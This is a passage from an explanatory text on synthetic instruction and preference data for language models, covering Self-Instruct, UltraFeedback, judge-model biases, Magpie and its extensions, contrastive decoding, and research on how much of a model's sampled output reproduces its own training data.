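This influence helps explain why each addition to a growing dataset tends to add less variety. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six seeds from 175, so the program rarely builds the same prompt twice. But every prompt draws on the same 175 tasks and two generated instructions derived from them, and the model's most likely continuations are similar from one prompt to the next. At the start, most of these continuations are new to the pool. By the time the pool holds 50,000 instructions, it probably contains many requests to write a poem or sort a list, so the filter rejects more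 of what the model produces and each new instruction costs more to generate.

The filter also becomes less effective. Some candidates that pass are unusual tasks, but others are familiar tasks in different words, like the verses on the ocean, and a measure of shared words can't distinguish between them. The number of instructions then grows faster than the variety of tasks. This could explain the lack of improvement beyond 16,000 instructions, but so could the many wrong answers.

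Ding and colleagues compared the variety of several datasets, including these three:

| Dataset | Conversations | Average tokens per conversation | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | Similarity of topics (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 69.8 | 24.9 | 0.733 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 91.1 | 42.8 | 0.727 |
| UltraChat | 1,468,352 | 1,467.4 | 74.3 | 0.702 |

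UltraChat's wording is about three times as varied as Self-Instruct's by this measure, but its topics are only slightly more varied. The topic comparison may understate UltraChat's variety, because its conversations are so long that their differences could partly average out. The researchers sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset for the topic comparison, so it doesn't measure how variety changes with dataset size.

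A loss of variety within one dataset is different from model collapse, in which models repeatedly train on their own output and gradually lose rare facts and styles. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". Developers can mostly avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. Several of these precautions also help preserve variety within a dataset, though filtering cannot add a subject that neither the seeds nor the teacher provided.

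### Preference labels from models

Models can also do the annotator's job of choosing between answers. The earliest documented large-scale case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022. As Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a model received a request, two answers labelled A and B, and principles from a written list, and had to choose the answer that better followed the principles. The software could end the prompt with "The answer is:" and take whichever token, A or B, the model gave the higher probability.

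UltraFeedback was the first prominent public dataset of this kind, and Lambert credits it with starting the widespread use of DPO. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets, including ShareGPT, UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4. It included stronger and weaker members of the same model family, because a reward model might otherwise have learned to recognise a good family's style instead of a good answer.

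GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written standards and giving reasons for its scores. This produced about a million scores, from which the researchers could form 340,025 preference pairs. They also had GPT-4 read each answer alone and give it a single overall score. Reward models trained on the two kinds of score predicted human choices about equally well on three test sets. On a fourth, the model trained on the detailed scores predicted 65.2% of choices correctly, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. Cui and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 applied its standards less consistently when it had nothing to compare an answer with. They deliberately added no conversations about safety, so models trained on the dataset learn little from it about when to refuse.

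Labels like these are attractive because they are cheap. At Lambert's 2026 estimate of less than a cent each, a model could judge UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs for under $3,400, while human judgments would cost at least $340,000. A team can also repeat the job within days if it decides to ask for something different.

Human and model labels also have different faults: by Lambert's rule of thumb, human judgements are noisy and model judgements are biased. Only noise averages out. If three people each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time, and more voters would do better still. A model that favours long answers makes the same mistake on every pair where the longer answer is worse, so collecting more labels from it only reinforces that bias in the student model. Other known biases include favouring answers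 in a certain position or style, and favouring the judge model's own answers.

Cui and colleagues' checks on GPT-4 as a judge show both effects. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers. Because ties were allowed, random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4's choices matched each student's about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 69% of cases, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise in individual students' judgments.

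The bias shows up in how often each judge preferred the researchers' own model to its competitors. On the same 266 pairs, the students gave it an average win rate of 64%, GPT-4 gave it 67% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet gave it 76%. GPT-4 also disagreed with the students on programming, mathematics and logic questions. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the students' verdicts. These are old judge models, and newer ones are much better at such problems. But the experiment shows why good agreement on average doesn't make a model a safe substitute for people on every type of question.

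Two 2025 studies, one by Miranda and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, looked for a way to combine human and model judgements. Lambert summarises them as finding that, when tests cover reasoning as well as chat, the best results come from sending a set of difficult examples to people and the rest to a model. The savings can be large. If a human judgement costs $5 and a model's costs a cent, judging 10,000 pairs costs $50,000 with people alone, but $5,090 if people judge a tenth of them and a model judges the rest.

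The right tenth is hard to identify before anyone has labelled it. Selecting by a model's uncertainty, the obvious method, can miss the examples on which a biased judge is confidently wrong, and those are where a person would help most. Sorting by subject avoids this problem but is cruder. Lambert says no study has yet established the right balance across all subjects, partly because academic groups struggle to get good human data.

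### What developers use in 2026

Synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data. Lambert considers them better than what most human writers can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert dates the change to the arrival of models as good as GPT-4, and thinks GPT-3.5-Turbo was not reliable enough to generate data or supervise its generation. Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat all relied on weaker models, so the errors in those datasets are a poor guide to what the same procedures would produce with a current teacher model.

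The datasets have also grown, mainly because the answers are longer. Alpaca has 52,000 requests and about 10 million tokens, or about 190 per request. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, has 1.2 million requests and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per request. Alpaca is now used mostly in beginners' guides, where its small size makes training quick.

Self-Instruct has become a baseline for newer methods, including Magpie, which reports a controlled comparison of the two. Another example of prompting from seeds is a small experiment in *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026). Its seeds are the technical specifications of online services, which list every operation a program can request and the information it must supply. Claude Sonnet 5 writes a plausible user request for an operation, then the call that would fulfil it. Ordinary software,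 rather than another model, checks the call against the specification. When the researchers planted errors in 44 calls, the checker caught 43.

They trained a very small model on 45 of these examples and tested it on services that were not in its training data. For the video-calling service Zoom, it chose the right operation 66% of the time, compared with 24% after training on Self-Instruct data. The gap was smaller for the cloud provider DigitalOcean, where results varied widely between runs. In a separate evaluation, accuracy fell from 49% for choosing the operation to 21% when the details of the call also had to be right. Automatic checks like these avoid the judge model's biases, but they can only confirm that a call is well formed, not that it does what the user wanted.

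Most requests have no such specification, so models do much of the checking. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that this builds the checking model's biases into the data.

For preference data, Lambert advises newcomers to try labels from models first and expects larger operations to add human labels later. A newer form of AI feedback gives the judging model a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A model usually writes the rubric, and another scores answers against it during reinforcement learning. Rubrics make the judge's task more specific and extend reinforcement learning to requests with no single correct answer.

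Reasoning models have also changed which teacher models developers choose. A student model learns more from the teacher's full reasoning than from its final answer, but companies with closed models stopped showing that reasoning to users. According to Lambert, developers now more often choose teachers with open weights, whose entire output they can record.

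## Extracting instructions through the chat template

Self-Instruct and its successors all need a prompt containing instructions or examples. Magpie, a method from June 2024, needs neither. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can end the input where the user's message should begin, and the model writes that message.

### From an empty template to a finished pair

Xu and colleagues write the input to an aligned model as

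$$x = T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post-query}}$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, the two $T$ terms are the fixed parts of the chat template on either side of it, and $\oplus$ concatenates sequences. Normally $q$ comes from a user, but Magpie gets it from the model in two steps.

The first input is $T_{\text{pre-query}}$ alone, which for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the user's header. A user's message can begin in many ways, so "What", "How", "I" and "Write" might all have a reasonable chance. Suppose the random draw picks "What", and later draws add "material", "should" and "I". Once the sequence reads "What material should I use to build a nest?", the end-of-turn marker becomes very likely, because it follows complete messages in the training data. When the software draws that marker, it stops and saves the text as $q$.

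The probability of getting a particular request of $k$ tokens this way is

$$p(q \mid T_{\text{pre-query}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(q_i \mid T_{\text{pre-query}}, q_1, \dots, q_{i-1})$$

The input is identical every time, so all the variety between requests comes from the random draws.

In the second step, the software puts the nest question between the two templates and runs the model on the full sequence $x$. The sequence now ends with the assistant's header, so the model writes an answer, which begins "Building a nest! That's a wonderful project!" The question and answer form one item of instruction data.

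Generating requests and answers in separate steps allows different settings for each. Requests should vary, so Xu and colleagues sample them at temperatures from 1 to 1.25. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so values above 1 raise the chance of unlikely tokens. For answers, the software always takes the most probable token, because Xu and colleagues wanted accurate and reliable answers and reasoned that this token is more likely to come from the model's training data.

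Higher temperatures made the requests more varied but lowered their quality ratings. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.2, the average distance between a request and its most similar neighbour rose from 0.33 to 0.50, while the average quality rating fell from 3.19 to 2.88 on a five-point scale. The researchers therefore combined several settings in each dataset.

Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on models whose developers masked the user's tokens during SFT, which means the models were never directly trained to predict requests at that stage. They suggest that such a model retains an implicit memory of the kinds of request it saw, but they did not test this. Some of the ability may also come from the base model, which has seen many questions in web text.

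### Choosing which pairs to keep

The raw output includes vague requests, repeats and poor answers. Xu and colleagues provide eight measures for filtering it, including request length, answer length and task type, and users can choose their own thresholds.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates the quality and difficulty of each request on separate five-point scales, without taking the answer into account. To rate quality, it writes a short assessment of the request's strengths and weaknesses, then picks a label from "very poor" to "excellent" for how clear, specific and coherent the request is. Before rating difficulty, it states what the user wants and what knowledge the task requires.

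The sixth measure, nearest-neighbour distance, detects repetition. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is the distance between a request's list and the closest other list. This can catch paraphrases that Self-Instruct's word-matching filter would miss, such as "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose some verses on the ocean". However, the standard Magpie filters only require the distance to be above zero, which removes little beyond exact repeats.

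The last two measures concern the answer. A reward model gives it a score, $r^*$, and a very low score often indicates a refusal or repetitive text. A fixed threshold for $r^*$ is crude, though. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same request, so their scores for answers to different requests may not be comparable.

The reward difference, $r^* - r_{\text{base}}$, avoids this problem. The Llama 3 base model answers the same request using URIAL, a prompt that shows how an assistant responds, and the reward model scores this answer as $r_{\text{base}}$. Suppose the aligned model's answer to the nest question scores −1 and the base model's scores −3. The difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% that an annotator would prefer the aligned model's answer. If the difference is zero or negative, a base model would probably learn little from the pair.

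Xu and colleagues used these filters to select 300,000 pairs from each of their two main datasets, Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro:

| Measure | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of request | "Good" or better | "Average" or better |
| Difficulty of request | "Medium" or harder | No limit |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Reward, $r^*$ | Not used | Above −12 |
| Reward difference, $r^* - r_{\text{base}}$ | Above 0 | Not used |
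| Length of answer, applied last | Longest 300,000 | Longest 300,000 |

The final row is somewhat suspect because judge models tend to give long answers higher scores just for being long, although they often contain more useful detail too. A student trained on the longest answers could therefore do better on tests with a judge model without becoming more useful to people. Xu and colleagues also tried five other filters on Magpie-Pro, and none of the six was best on every benchmark.

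### Conversations, chosen subjects and preference pairs

To extend a pair into a conversation, the software adds another pre-query template after the first answer. The input becomes

$$T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus q_1 \oplus T_{\text{post-query}} \oplus r_1 \oplus T_{\text{pre-query}}$$

where $r_1$ is the first answer, and the model continues with a second request, $q_2$. After the question about nests, this might ask how to keep the materials dry. The model answers $q_2$ in the usual way. Xu and colleagues produced 300,000 two-turn conversations with each of their two teachers.

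A system message placed before the pre-query template steers the model towards requests on a particular subject. The one for mathematics describes an assistant that helps with maths problems and adds, "The user will ask you a wide range of complex mathematical questions." This describes a conversation in which the next user message would probably be about mathematics, without asking the model to write a question. Similar messages produce requests for code or translation.

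A system message can also set the language of the generated instructions. For example, a Chinese message describing an assistant that answers questions in Chinese led to a request about the basic concepts and history of AI. Quality is harder to judge in less common languages. Xu and colleagues print an Italian request with a misspelt verb and swap its label with that of a Portuguese request. A fluent speaker should check a sample of such data before it is used for training.

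Using a specialised teacher model is another way to choose the subject of the instructions. For example, Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct produced a question about how a rectangle's area changes when its sides double.

Xu and colleagues recommend leaving out the system message unless there is a reason to include one. When they added a general message describing a helpful, polite assistant, the requests became easier and their quality ratings fell.

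To build preference pairs, Xu and colleagues first selected good requests from a range of task types. For each request, the teacher wrote five answers at a temperature of 0.8, and a reward model scored them. The researchers kept the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the other three. They built 100,000 pairs this way with each teacher.

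Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers gives a clear contrast, but the result depends heavily on the reward model. If that model scores long answers too highly, the chosen answers will tend to be long. The same procedure with a weaker reward model produced worse student models.

### Scale and cost

Xu and colleagues ran both teachers on a server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, so the number of GPU hours is four times the running time.

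| | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| Pairs | 3 million | 1 million |
| Hours to write the requests | 1.55 | 3.5 |
| Hours to write the answers | 50 | 150 |
| GPU hours | 206 | 614 |
| Cost per 1,000 pairs | $0.12 | $1.10 |
| Total cost | $360 | $1,100 |

Generating the requests took about 3% of the time for Air and 2% for Pro, mostly because they are much shorter than the answers. On that basis, three million requests cost about $11.

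Together, the two datasets cost $1,460. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs $1 to $10, so the same money would buy between 146 and 1,460 judgements, and four million judgements would cost at least $4 million. This comparison is limited because a human judgement records which of two answers a person preferred, whereas a Magpie pair contains no human opinion. Alpaca is a closer comparison, since a model also wrote its requests and answers. It cost just under a cent per pair, about 80 times as much as Air and 9 times as much as Pro, although its creators paid OpenAI's 2023 prices.

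The figures for Magpie cover only generation. Filtering adds to the cost, because a model has to rate every request and, for the reward difference, the base model has to write another answer. Magpie also benefits from alignment training that Meta had already paid for. Xu and colleagues put the alignment data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at more than ten million examples, and without that training the model could not have written good answers so cheaply.

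Low costs have made it easy to repeat the process with new teacher models. Xu and colleagues, who publish their data as Magpie-Align, now list over 13.4 million pairs from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. They also list 50,000 conversations that the company Argilla generated with Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model.

### What the data contains

More than half of the requests in Magpie-Pro are for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics are the next most common. Magpie-Air has a similar mix but less creative writing.

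Some of the requests that Xu and colleagues print are elaborate. One describes a tank of 1,000 litres that loses a fifth of its water on the first day, then three tenths, two fifths and three quarters of the remaining water on the next three days. The solution must be in whole numbers, which is possible because the tank holds 800, 560, 336 and finally 84 litres. Other requests are more ordinary, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" One is a well-known puzzle about three switches and three light bulbs, so at least some of the requests are not new.

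Xu and colleagues say that Magpie's mixture of tasks matches what people ask for in practice. WildChat suggests otherwise: users asked for help with writing in 61.9% of its sampled English conversations. The comparison is inconclusive because WildChat's users were unusual and the two teams categorized requests differently, but it is a reason not to treat Magpie's requests as a representative sample of what users want.

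The requests appear to be varied. On a measure of how similar a dataset's topics are, where lower scores mean more variety, Air scored 0.05 and Pro 0.06, compared with 0.09 for Evol-Instruct, 0.10 for UltraChat and 0.13 for Alpaca. Xu and colleagues took the measure from the UltraChat paper, where Alpaca scored 0.727, so the two sets of results are clearly not on the same scale. Both studies rank UltraChat as more varied than Alpaca.

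To check safety, the researchers used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels harmful text. It classed 99.128% of Air and 99.347% of Pro as safe, leaving about 26,000 pairs in Air and 6,500 in Pro. Around 70% of these fall under specialised advice, a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice as well as claims that something dangerous is safe. Violent crime, hate and sexual content are very rare.

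A low rate of harmful requests leaves few examples of how to refuse one, which is a risk for models trained on the data. For example, Magpie-Align's own chat model, *MagpieLM-8B-Chat-v0.1*, may produce unsafe content because its training included no specific safety stage, according to its model card.

The main weakness of this analysis is that nearly all the graders belong to the same model family as the teachers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated its own requests and those of the larger Llama 3 model. Llama Guard 2 and the reward models are also versions of Llama 3. Models sometimes rate their own writing higher than other models' writing, and related models may miss the same flaws.

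To test for this, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct rate Air's requests again, and it rated them even higher for quality and difficulty than Llama had. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't show the ratings are accurate, since two small models could both be too generous. The check also covered only the requests. For Self-Instruct, a person read 200 examples and found that 54% were valid in every part. A similar count for Magpie would be more informative than another model's ratings, especially about whether the answers are correct.

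### Where the method breaks down

Magpie needs control over the raw input, which closed services don't normally allow. If a customer sends an empty message, the service still adds both parts of the template, so the input becomes $T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus T_{\text{post-query}}$. Because the input ends with the assistant's header, the model will probably reply with something like an offer of help. The customer can still ask the model to invent user requests, but that is ordinary prompting. Xu and colleagues present Magpie only as a method for open-weight models.

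The method doesn't work equally well on all model families. According to the project's code repository (Magpie-Align, 2024), it works well with Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Phi 3. Gemma 2 needs a filter between the two steps. For Llama 3.1, the software has to lower the probability of formatting symbols, which would otherwise appear in the requests. Llama 2, Mistral, Yi, Vicuna and the first Gemma models produce usable text but may need both corrections. It is unclear why the families differ so much.

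When a conversation is extended past the first answer, the model sometimes continues as the assistant instead of writing the user's next message. The 8B model does this more often than the 70B one. ChatGPT had the same problem when it was used to build UltraChat. One likely reason is that most of the text so far is in the assistant's style, and only a short header indicates a change of speaker. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem with a system message explaining that the user will ask follow-up questions.

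Random draws also produce few demanding tasks. In the temperature tests, the average difficulty rating stayed between 2.2 and 2.3, where 2 means "easy" and 3 means "medium". Both main datasets had few reasoning problems, and models trained on them did poorly in mathematics. Xu and colleagues then added 150,000 requests for mathematics, code and reasoning, which narrowed the gap with Meta's own model but did not close it. In January 2025, Magpie-Align released another 250,000 reasoning examples, made with help from Skywork-o1 and QwQ, two models that write out their reasoning.

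Drawing more samples from the empty template would be an inefficient way to collect rare kinds of request. If one request in 200 is a hard reasoning problem, collecting 100,000 of them takes 20 million draws and a reliable way to recognise the hard ones. A system message raises the proportion directly, but it requires deciding in advance what the data should cover.

### Putting a document or an image first

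Later researchers have put other material before the pre-query template. *LongMagpie* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates data for training models to handle long documents. Such data is tedious for people to write because they must read each document first. The input is $D \oplus T_{\text{pre-query}}$, where $D$ is a document. Every probability in the product for $q$ then also depends on $D$, so the model tends to write a question about the document. The model then answers the question with the document still in its context.

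The documents are educational web pages that average about 1,600 tokens. Some outputs, particularly from small models, continue the document instead of asking about it. Gao and colleagues therefore keep only outputs that end in a question mark and have no more than 1,500 characters. This filter takes little compute and is probably effective, but it rejects legitimate requests such as "Summarise the main argument."

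Pages of this length are too short to train a model for long inputs, so after generating a question and answer, the researchers mix the source page with up to ten random ones, which can bring the total to around 17,600 tokens. The extra pages are unrelated to the question, so the task is mainly to find the right page and ignore the rest, though the researchers describe it as a test of reasoning across documents.

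Gao and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on several datasets. They averaged its scores on three benchmarks for long inputs and, separately, on seven for short ones:

| Training data | Long inputs | Short inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59.55 | 63.32 |
| ChatQA, an existing long-document dataset | 60.28 | 63.58 |
| LongMagpie, source page only | 60.19 | 63.20 |
| LongMagpie, up to ten extra pages | 62.56 | 62.37 |
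| The same, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher | 59.61 | 62.18 |
| LongMagpie with ten extra pages, mixed with UltraChat | 61.60 | 64.10 |

LongMagpie has the best score for long inputs, but the template may not be the main reason. The method does no better than ChatQA when it uses only the source page, and it scores higher when the researchers add unrelated pages. The teacher model matters about as much. With the small teacher, LongMagpie scores almost the same as ordinary Magpie data, which contains no long documents.

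The differences are also modest. On LongBench v2, one of the three benchmarks for long inputs, LongMagpie leads ChatQA by about 18 of 503 questions. Mixing in UltraChat lowers the score on long inputs by about a point but recovers the loss on short ones, which would be worthwhile for a general assistant.

The same idea works less well with images. In *Instruction Mining From Images*, Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues (2026) put pictures before the template of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text. Without further guidance, the model tended to write captions or descriptions instead of requests, so the researchers added system messages such as "Ask a question about one of the objects in this image." These are explicit instructions, so this version gives up much of what distinguishes Magpie from ordinary prompting.

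Kasoura and colleagues took 5,000 images from each part of a large public collection, scored the resulting pairs with a reward model and kept the best 10,000. Three sets of general questions about pictures supplied 40% of these, while charts, diagrams and financial tables supplied far fewer. The researchers suggest that the teacher writes worse requests for complicated images, which the reward model then rejects. The reward model reads only text, so it can't check whether an answer matches the picture. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept, and the data's value remains unknown without tests of a model trained on it.

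### Contrastive decoding for the answers

Another recent method changes only how the teacher writes its answers. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe that an aligned model's answers combine world knowledge from pretraining with the ability to follow instructions, which it gained later. Earlier research suggests that SFT is a poor way to pass on a teacher's knowledge, so the knowledge in these answers may act as noise, which their method, CoDIT, tries to reduce.

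CoDIT runs the aligned teacher and its own base model side by side. At each position in the answer, it gives every candidate token $v$ a score:

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{aligned}}(v) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the answer so far. The software picks the token with the highest score, so it favours tokens that alignment made more likely. Like CoDIT's score, Magpie's reward difference subtracts the base model's contribution, but it is calculated for complete answers rather than token by token.

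Suppose the aligned model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and "Sure" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.45 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding would pick "The", but CoDIT picks "Sure" because its contrastive score is 2.08, compared with 0.11 for "The".

Used alone, this rule can select nonsense. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the aligned model and 0.000001 in the base model would score 6.91 and beat both. CoDIT therefore considers only tokens that satisfy

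$$P_{\text{aligned}}(v) \ge \alpha \, \max_w P_{\text{aligned}}(w)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a token in this example needs a probability of at least 0.05, which rules out the nonsense.

Ichinose and colleagues also give a mathematical interpretation. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the teacher's parameters between the base model and the aligned one. If this change is small, then approximately

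$$s(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top} \, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction of parameter change that would make $v$ more likely. A high score therefore means that alignment moved the parameters in roughly that direction. On this view, the answers contain information about the whole change, and even a student with a different architecture can learn from it. In the researchers' measurements, training on CoDIT's answers moved a student's parameters in a direction closer to the teacher's own change than training on ordinary answers did.

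The researchers took 250,333 English requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so people wrote the requests and only the answers were synthetic. They tested three teachers with three students each. In all nine pairs, training the student on CoDIT's answers instead of the teacher's ordinary ones raised its score on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. It also raised the student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the student's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, in all nine.

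The results were less consistent on MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations. Response length may explain part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For one pair, the win rate rose from 52.55% to 58.73%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 47.92% to 44.07%. The corrected rate rose for the other eight pairs.

CoDIT's datasets also beat the filtered version of Magpie-Pro by a wide margin, but contrastive decoding explains only a small part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.85 on WildBench after training on Magpie-Pro, 43.95 after training on Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers to the LMSYS requests, and 48.34 after training on CoDIT's answers. Contrastive decoding therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain. The rest comes from a newer teacher, requests from real users, or both, and this comparison can't separate the two.

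CoDIT needs the weights of both the aligned teacher and its base model, and some developers publish only the aligned model. It also has to run two models for every token, which adds computation to the step that already requires the most. A team with both sets of weights could combine CoDIT with Magpie, since Magpie changes where requests come from and CoDIT changes how the teacher answers them.

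## How much of the output is the model's own training data

The requests that Magpie collects might be new or might repeat requests from the teacher's alignment data. Xu and colleagues could not check, because that data is private. They also did not explain why the method works even on models whose developers masked the user's tokens during SFT. Barbero and colleagues, a team largely from Google DeepMind, studied both questions in October 2025, using models whose training data is public.

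### Finding the nearest training example

One experiment used OLMo 2 13B and its SFT data. The model was given its pre-query template and continued it at a temperature of 1, typically producing both a request and an answer. A million samples were collected this way, and each was matched to the closest training example.

Which example is closest depends on the measure. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Scaling it by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

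$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Barbero and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.9 for memorisation, which they borrowed from Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. By that standard, a negligible share of 100,000 samples counted as memorised. Changing "55 inches" to "54 inches" replaces one of nine characters, which gives a similarity of 0.89, just below the threshold.

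They then repeated the search with an embedding model, which Magpie also uses to detect repeated requests. They removed the template's special tokens and converted each request, together with its answer, into a list of numbers called an embedding. They measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their embeddings, scaled so that identical texts score 1.

One sample is a multiple-choice question about the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y, and the training set contains the same question. Both texts give the correct answer, 5184, as option E, but the other four options differ. Their string similarity is only 0.699, while their embedding similarity is 0.986. The explanation in the training example has lost its exponent formatting, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64", and the sample's explanation contains the same garbled expression.

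Barbero and colleagues call a sample semantically memorised if its embedding similarity to a training example is above 0.95. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts such samples by at least a factor of ten.

Part of that gap comes from comparing whole blocks of text. In another case, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word but answered it with a single number, whereas the training example has five answer options and some working. The embedding similarity is 0.97 and the string similarity is 0.43. A string comparison of the questions alone would probably have detected the match.

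### What the threshold separates

Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 by reading samples at different levels of similarity. Some of the pairs they print show what the numbers mean:

| Sample from the model | Nearest training example | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Price of saris listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with mostly different options | 0.98 |
| Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister | 0.95 |
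| How many people shared a pizza of 16 slices, with 4 left over | How many friends shared a pizza of 24 slices, with 8 left over | 0.94 |
| Cost of renting a car for a week, with a charge per mile | Cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair | 0.90 |
| Number of days between the start and end of a class project | Hours a professor needs to review students' projects | 0.85 |
| Which musical contains Kurt Weill's "September Song" | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" | 0.75 |

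Unrelated questions can score 0.75, so most of the useful range is between 0.75 and 1. Almost everyone would call the sari question a copy, but the Emily and pizza problems are less clear. They differ from their matches in much the same way, yet the cut-off counts only Emily's as memorised. A stricter reader might count neither as memorised and see both as new problems built on an old pattern.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that the copy is as useful as the original. Barbero and colleagues reason that two texts with the same meaning should count as the same training example. But in the sari sample, the model calculated a price of 324 rupees and chose the option of 338, when the correct price is 342. The similarity was still 0.98, even though the wrong answer matters much more for a student model than the copied question.

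The chat template brings the output closer to the SFT data. In a separate test with 1,000 samples for each prefix, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857 when the model received only the start-of-text token and 0.892 when the user's header followed that token. Barbero and colleagues attribute the rise to the link between the template's special tokens and alignment data, and offer this as an explanation of why Magpie works.

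An average of 0.892 is close to the score of the two car rental problems, so a typical sample seems to share its subject and form with a training example without repeating its content. Some samples are much closer, but the average does not show how many.

In a summary for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Barbero and colleagues write that models leak "at least ten times more training data than previously believed". This figure compares two ways of counting, and the lower count is negligible, so most of the output could still be new.

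### Which examples come back

The researchers also searched in the other direction, finding the most similar of the million samples for each training example. This measures coverage, or how much of the original dataset someone could recover. Coverage was very uneven. Examples were more likely to be recovered if similar ones had also appeared in pretraining or midtraining, or if the SFT data contained many versions of the same problem.

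More sampling can only increase coverage, but the gains should slow because common types of problem keep reappearing, while an unusual request may take a very large number of draws to appear. The examples a competitor would most want, those that no other dataset contains, are probably among the hardest to recover.

This pattern also makes it harder to tell where a match came from. If a problem in the SFT data resembles problems in the pretraining text, a sample similar to it may be due more to pretraining. The search covered only the SFT examples, so it would trace the match to them either way.

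### Training a model on the extracted samples

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the samples could replace the original data by training OLMo 2 7B twice, once on the real SFT set and once on about 930,000 extracted samples. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the samples, which came to about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original set.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original data | Extracted data | Change |
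|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 49.44 | 51.61 | +2.17 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 61.23 | 60.52 | −0.71 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.77 | 17.05 | −3.72 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 73.77 | 78.47 | +4.70 |
| PopQA | Facts about named things | 25.29 | 24.90 | −0.39 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 51.10 | 55.29 | +4.19 |
| IFEval | Following explicit constraints | 66.17 | 50.28 | −15.89 |
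| DROP | Reading comprehension | 59.45 | 59.23 | −0.22 |

Small differences mean little here, because when the researchers repeated the original training, their scores differed from the released model's by up to 2.5 points. The loss on IFEval is much larger. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the samples included too few requests with explicit constraints, such as a word limit. The samples' coverage could also explain the gain on GSM8K, since school arithmetic is prominent among those they print.

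The result shows that the samples are useful training data, but it is weak evidence that they are copies. A teacher that generated new requests of the same kinds might produce an equally good student. A comparison with samples that excluded all near copies would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model to reproduce text from its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards updates the model based on solutions it writes itself. Barbero and colleagues therefore expected Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B to copy less, since its developers trained it from the Qwen2.5 base model using this kind of reinforcement learning on public data.

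Of 100,000 samples generated from the opening of that model's template, several reproduced training questions word for word. One was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) and (2 + 3z). The model also worked through the division and reached the correct quotient. It is very unlikely to have produced all of those coefficients by chance, although the question might already have been in the base model's pretraining text.

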